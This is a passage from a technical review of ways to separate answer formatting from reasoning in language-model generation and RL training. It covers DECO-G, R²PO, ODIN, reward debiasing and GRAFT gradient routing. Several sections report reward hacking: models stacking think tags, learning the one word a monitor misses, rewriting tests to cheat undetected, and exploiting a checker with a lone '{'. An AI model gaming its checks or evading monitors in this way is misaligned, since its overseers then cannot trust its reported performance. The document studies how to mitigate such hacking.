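Three newer closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost nothing on average unless the software constrained their decoding. The tax is therefore avoidable, and for such models a second call may not be worth roughly doubling the number of tokens. Reinforcement learning with a fixed format might also remove the tax, but this experiment involved no training.

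### At generation time: a separate module for the format

Deng, Kung and Peng (2025), in *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation*, keep a single pass but take the format request out of the prompt. Their system, DECO-G, gives the language model only the problem and gives the required template to a second module. For each possible next token, this module estimates the chance that the finished response will fit the template. The system then combines the two:

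P(token) ∝ P_model(token) × P_format(token)^γ

The exponent γ sets how strongly the module steers. Suppose the template requires the phrase "The final answer is", and the model has written "The". The model gives "total" a probability of 0.6 and "final" a probability of 0.1, while the module estimates the chance that the output will eventually fit the template as 0.1 after "total" and 0.9 after "final". With γ = 1, the products are 0.06 for "total" and 0.09 for "final", so "final" becomes more likely. With γ = 2, the products are 0.006 and 0.081.

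The module can look ahead because it contains a hidden Markov model, a simple statistical model of word sequences. Deng and colleagues fitted it to over a million of the language model's own responses. Ordinary constrained decoding only checks whether the next token is allowed, whereas DECO-G can let the model finish its working and guide it towards the phrase when the phrase fits.

On GSM8K, DECO-G followed the template every time and scored higher than asking for the phrase in the prompt or forcing it with constrained decoding:

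| Model | Prompt only: follows template | Prompt only: accuracy | Constrained decoding: accuracy | DECO-G: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 82.3% | 81.3% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 83.6% | 82.7% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.4% | 90.5% | 88.3% | 91.7% |

If a response outside the template never counts as correct, then dividing the second column by the first gives the accuracy of prompting alone among well-formed responses, which is 85.5% for Llama, 85.3% for Qwen2.5 and 92.9% for Qwen3. So for Llama and Qwen3, DECO-G's lead over prompting could come entirely from more of the answers being readable. Only Qwen2.5 seems to have solved more problems.

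DECO-G took 5.1 milliseconds per token, compared with 3.1 for plain generation. Using it inside reinforcement learning would be harder. Each language model needs its own hidden Markov model, so the module's estimates would gradually go out of date as training changed the language model. The module also changes which tokens the system samples, and the training loss would have to account for that.

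### Inside RL training: a separate head for exploration

*R²PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates the policy that generates training rollouts from the one that answers users. It adds a small network, the Rollout-Head, which takes the model's internal state as input and adjusts the score of every possible next token. Training alternates between two stages. In the first, only the head learns, and a rollout gets a higher score if few others in its group got the same reward. If one answer in a group of eight is right, it scores 1 and each wrong answer scores 1/7. In the second, the head is fixed and generates the rollouts, while the main model learns from them with the usual rewards. Developers discard the head after training.

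This separation is looser than the previous two, because the main model still earns a reward for using answer tags. The head also accounts for less than half of the improvement on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-3B scored 80.7% with GRPO and 83.2% with the full method, but it scored 82.2% when Wang and colleagues left out the head and only froze different parts of the model in turn. For Qwen3-8B, GRPO and the full method scored about the same.

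On GSM8K, the model trained with the Rollout-Head gave slightly shorter responses than GRPO. Its wrong answers averaged 281.6 tokens, compared with 295.3 for GRPO, and its correct answers averaged 204.1 tokens, about 8 fewer than GRPO's.

The format reward mistakenly checked only that the think and answer tags were present, while the evaluation script required each tag exactly once. Late in GRPO training, the model began to write several think blocks per response, and the format error rate rose from 0.125% at step 100 to 46.6% at step 3,000.

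Wang and colleagues tested whether the Rollout-Head protects against this by putting extra think tags into successful rollouts for 10 steps, starting at step 2,000, and following both models to step 2,100. GRPO's error rate reached 0.875%, while the Rollout-Head model's stayed at 0%. The reported rates are all multiples of 0.125%, which suggests 800 responses, so the difference would be only seven responses. The paper also gives two error rates for GRPO at step 2,000, 0.125% in this test and 2.75% in another table, and the gap between them is larger than the effect. A comparison at step 3,000, where GRPO had a serious problem, would be much more informative. Counting the tags in the reward would also have removed the incentive for extra tags without any new component.

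### Inside RL training: scoring only the answer

A much simpler way to separate the two is to delete the reasoning block before scoring. The training program removes everything between the think tags and passes only the rest to the checker or judge. If the model writes "check: 42 / 7 = 6" in its reasoning, an extractor that looks for the last number can't pick up the 6. Headings and confident phrases in the reasoning can't affect a judge's score either, and a length penalty on the visible answer doesn't discourage long reasoning.

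*DeepSeek-R1* describes a helpfulness reward that covers only the final summary, so that it interferes less with the reasoning. The paper doesn't include a comparison run without this restriction.

Reasoning tokens removed from the checker's input still receive the rollout's advantage during the update, so training can reinforce habits in the reasoning along with good answers. The checker also can't discourage habits in text it doesn't receive. DeepSeek had to add a separate reward on the chain of thought to stop R1 from mixing languages.

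### Inside RL training: a length score to throw away

Learned reward models often favour long responses. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tried to isolate this preference inside the reward model. They gave it two outputs, one for quality (Q) and one for length (L), and trained the sum Q + L to predict which response people preferred. An extra loss pushed length information out of the first output and into the second:

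extra loss = |correlation of Q with length| − correlation of L with length

Another term kept the two outputs from relying on the same internal features. During reinforcement learning, only Q served as the reward.

On held-out human preferences, the correlation between reward and length fell to about zero, and accuracy hardly changed. But splitting the test by length shows that some bias remained:

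| Reward model | All pairs | Preferred response is longer | Preferred response is shorter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| *ODIN* | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

When people preferred the shorter response, even the corrected model agreed with them less than half the time. This may be because the extra loss measures the correlation across a batch of different prompts, whereas the test compares two responses to the same prompt.

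The method still helped in training. When responses averaged 210 tokens or more, GPT-4 rated models trained on Q higher than models of similar response length trained on a standard reward. This held for both PPO and a simpler algorithm called ReMax. Eight students who compared responses of similar length also preferred those from the models trained on Q.

Later work extended the idea to other features. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, point out that *ODIN* measures only linear correlation. They train a second network to predict an unwanted attribute, such as format, length or flattery, from the reward model's internal state, and train the reward model to make that prediction fail. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* instead adjusts particular neurons while the reward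 model scores responses. Both methods require developers to name the unwanted features in advance.

It is also unclear how much of a feature to remove. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained a model on scores from a critic, a network that estimates how good a response is, with four strengths of length correction, from none to full. Response length changed by −35%, −4%, +13% and +34% respectively. The uncorrected scores favoured short responses, and full correction made the model more verbose, so the best setting was somewhere in between.

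Researchers can't reliably find that setting with a fixed test set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction that works, one that goes too far and one that shifts the pressure to another flaw can all produce the same scores on such a set, even if the researcher knows the true reward of every response in it. They recommend optimizing at least two models against the corrected reward and measuring how length, confidence and flattery change along with correctness.

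### Inside RL training: parameters to throw away

GRAFT makes the separation in the model's weights. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) add two small sets of neurons, the retain adapter and the forget adapter, to every layer of a frozen model. A monitor flags responses that show an unwanted behaviour. Flagged responses update only the forget adapter, at double strength, while all other responses update both adapters. After training, developers delete the forget adapter. GRAFT builds on gradient routing, a method introduced by Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) that controls which parameters each training example can change.

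One test task is to say what colour a banana is. The right answer earns a reward of 1, and each intensifier, such as "actually" or "indeed", earns an unintended bonus of 0.1. The monitor catches "actually" but misses "indeed". For a group of four responses, the table compares GRAFT with subtracting 2 from the reward of each flagged response. GRAFT leaves flagged responses out of the group average, so its average here is 1.05.

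| Response | Reward | Flagged | Advantage with penalty | Advantage with GRAFT | GRAFT updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "yellow" | 1.0 | No | +0.92 | −0.12 | Both adapters |
| "actually yellow" | 1.1 | Yes | −0.57 | +0.12 | Forget only |
| "indeed yellow" | 1.1 | No | +1.00 | +0.12 | Both adapters |
| "actually green" | 0.1 | Yes | −1.35 | −2.26 | Forget only |

The penalty makes "indeed" the best choice, so the model learns to use the one word the monitor misses. Under GRAFT, the model has no reason to prefer "indeed" to "actually". But "indeed" still updates the retain adapter, so the method works only if the forget adapter takes over most of the habit. Ward and colleagues suggest that a model that already gets the bonus with "actually" has little to gain from trying other words, or that the forget adapter absorbs related habits. They call their evidence for absorption weak.

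SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, was trained on six tasks that rewarded intensifiers, flattery, repeated phrases or copying the input. Penalizing flagged responses or filtering them out left almost only the versions of each habit that went undetected. GRAFT reduced unwanted behaviour more than any other method tested, and the model still got better at the tasks, though often by less than with a penalty.

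The results depend on the set-up. For part of each batch, the model was trained with the forget adapter switched off and a penalty on flagged responses. Without this training, task performance fell to nearly zero on two of the six tasks. On an addition task, the finished model still had the habit about 60% of the time when the monitor could see a different set of intensifiers.

GRAFT also worked on Qwen3-8B in a number game where the model could cheat by rewriting the test for its own answer. Its solve rate on a version that didn't allow cheating rose from 60.2% to 79.2%, while its rate of cheating fell from 4.7% to 1.6%. After training with a penalty, the model cheated in an undetected way in about 26% of responses. (A further experiment with a 32B model used imitation rather than reinforcement learning.)

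The habits in the small experiments resemble those that format rewards and biased judges encourage, so GRAFT could plausibly remove flattery, padding or unnecessary headings. It suits habits that appear in some responses and that a monitor catches only some of the time. If nearly every correct response has headings, the monitor flags nearly all of them, and most of what the model learns about the problem goes into the adapter that developers delete. In a similar failure, the small model cheated on every prompt of a sorting task and never learned to sort. For a habit that a program can detect perfectly, such as a duplicate tag, an ordinary penalty is simpler. Ward and colleagues did not test boxes, tags or bullet points.

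### Parsing at the boundary

Separation may only move the parsing problem, because the formatter in a two-turn system has to find the answer in free text, as the extractor did before. A language model will handle "so the total is 42 dollars" better than a rule that accepts only boxed answers, but it can also complete the solution itself. If the first model stops at "6 × 7" and the formatter writes 42, reinforcement learning would reward an unfinished response. The two-turn scores that are higher than those of the corresponding free-form answers suggest that this could happen. One safeguard would be to accept the formatter's answer only if the first model's text states it.

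The model could also learn to exploit the formatter, as Qwen2.5-7B exploited a fine-tuned checker with a single "{". An overly helpful formatter might turn such text into a plausible answer. Keeping the formatter's weights fixed makes it easier to audit but doesn't prevent the model from exploiting it.

To delete the reasoning block, a program also has to find where it ends. One of the GRPO responses that Wang and colleagues print opens a second and a third think block without closing them. A program that deletes only complete blocks would pass the reasoning in these unclosed blocks to the checker, while one that deletes everything after an unclosed tag would also remove the answer. Giving such responses a zero would make the closing tag a format requirement again.

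A single tag closing the reasoning is much easier to get right than a page of valid JSON or LaTeX, and a model can learn it before reinforcement learning starts. The training program could also write the boundary, by stopping the reasoning at a set point and inserting "The answer is" for the model to complete. If the loss excludes the inserted words, the model gets no direct reward for producing them. The model would still have to finish reasoning before the cutoff, and the checker would still have to recognise that "42 dollars" and 42 are the same answer.
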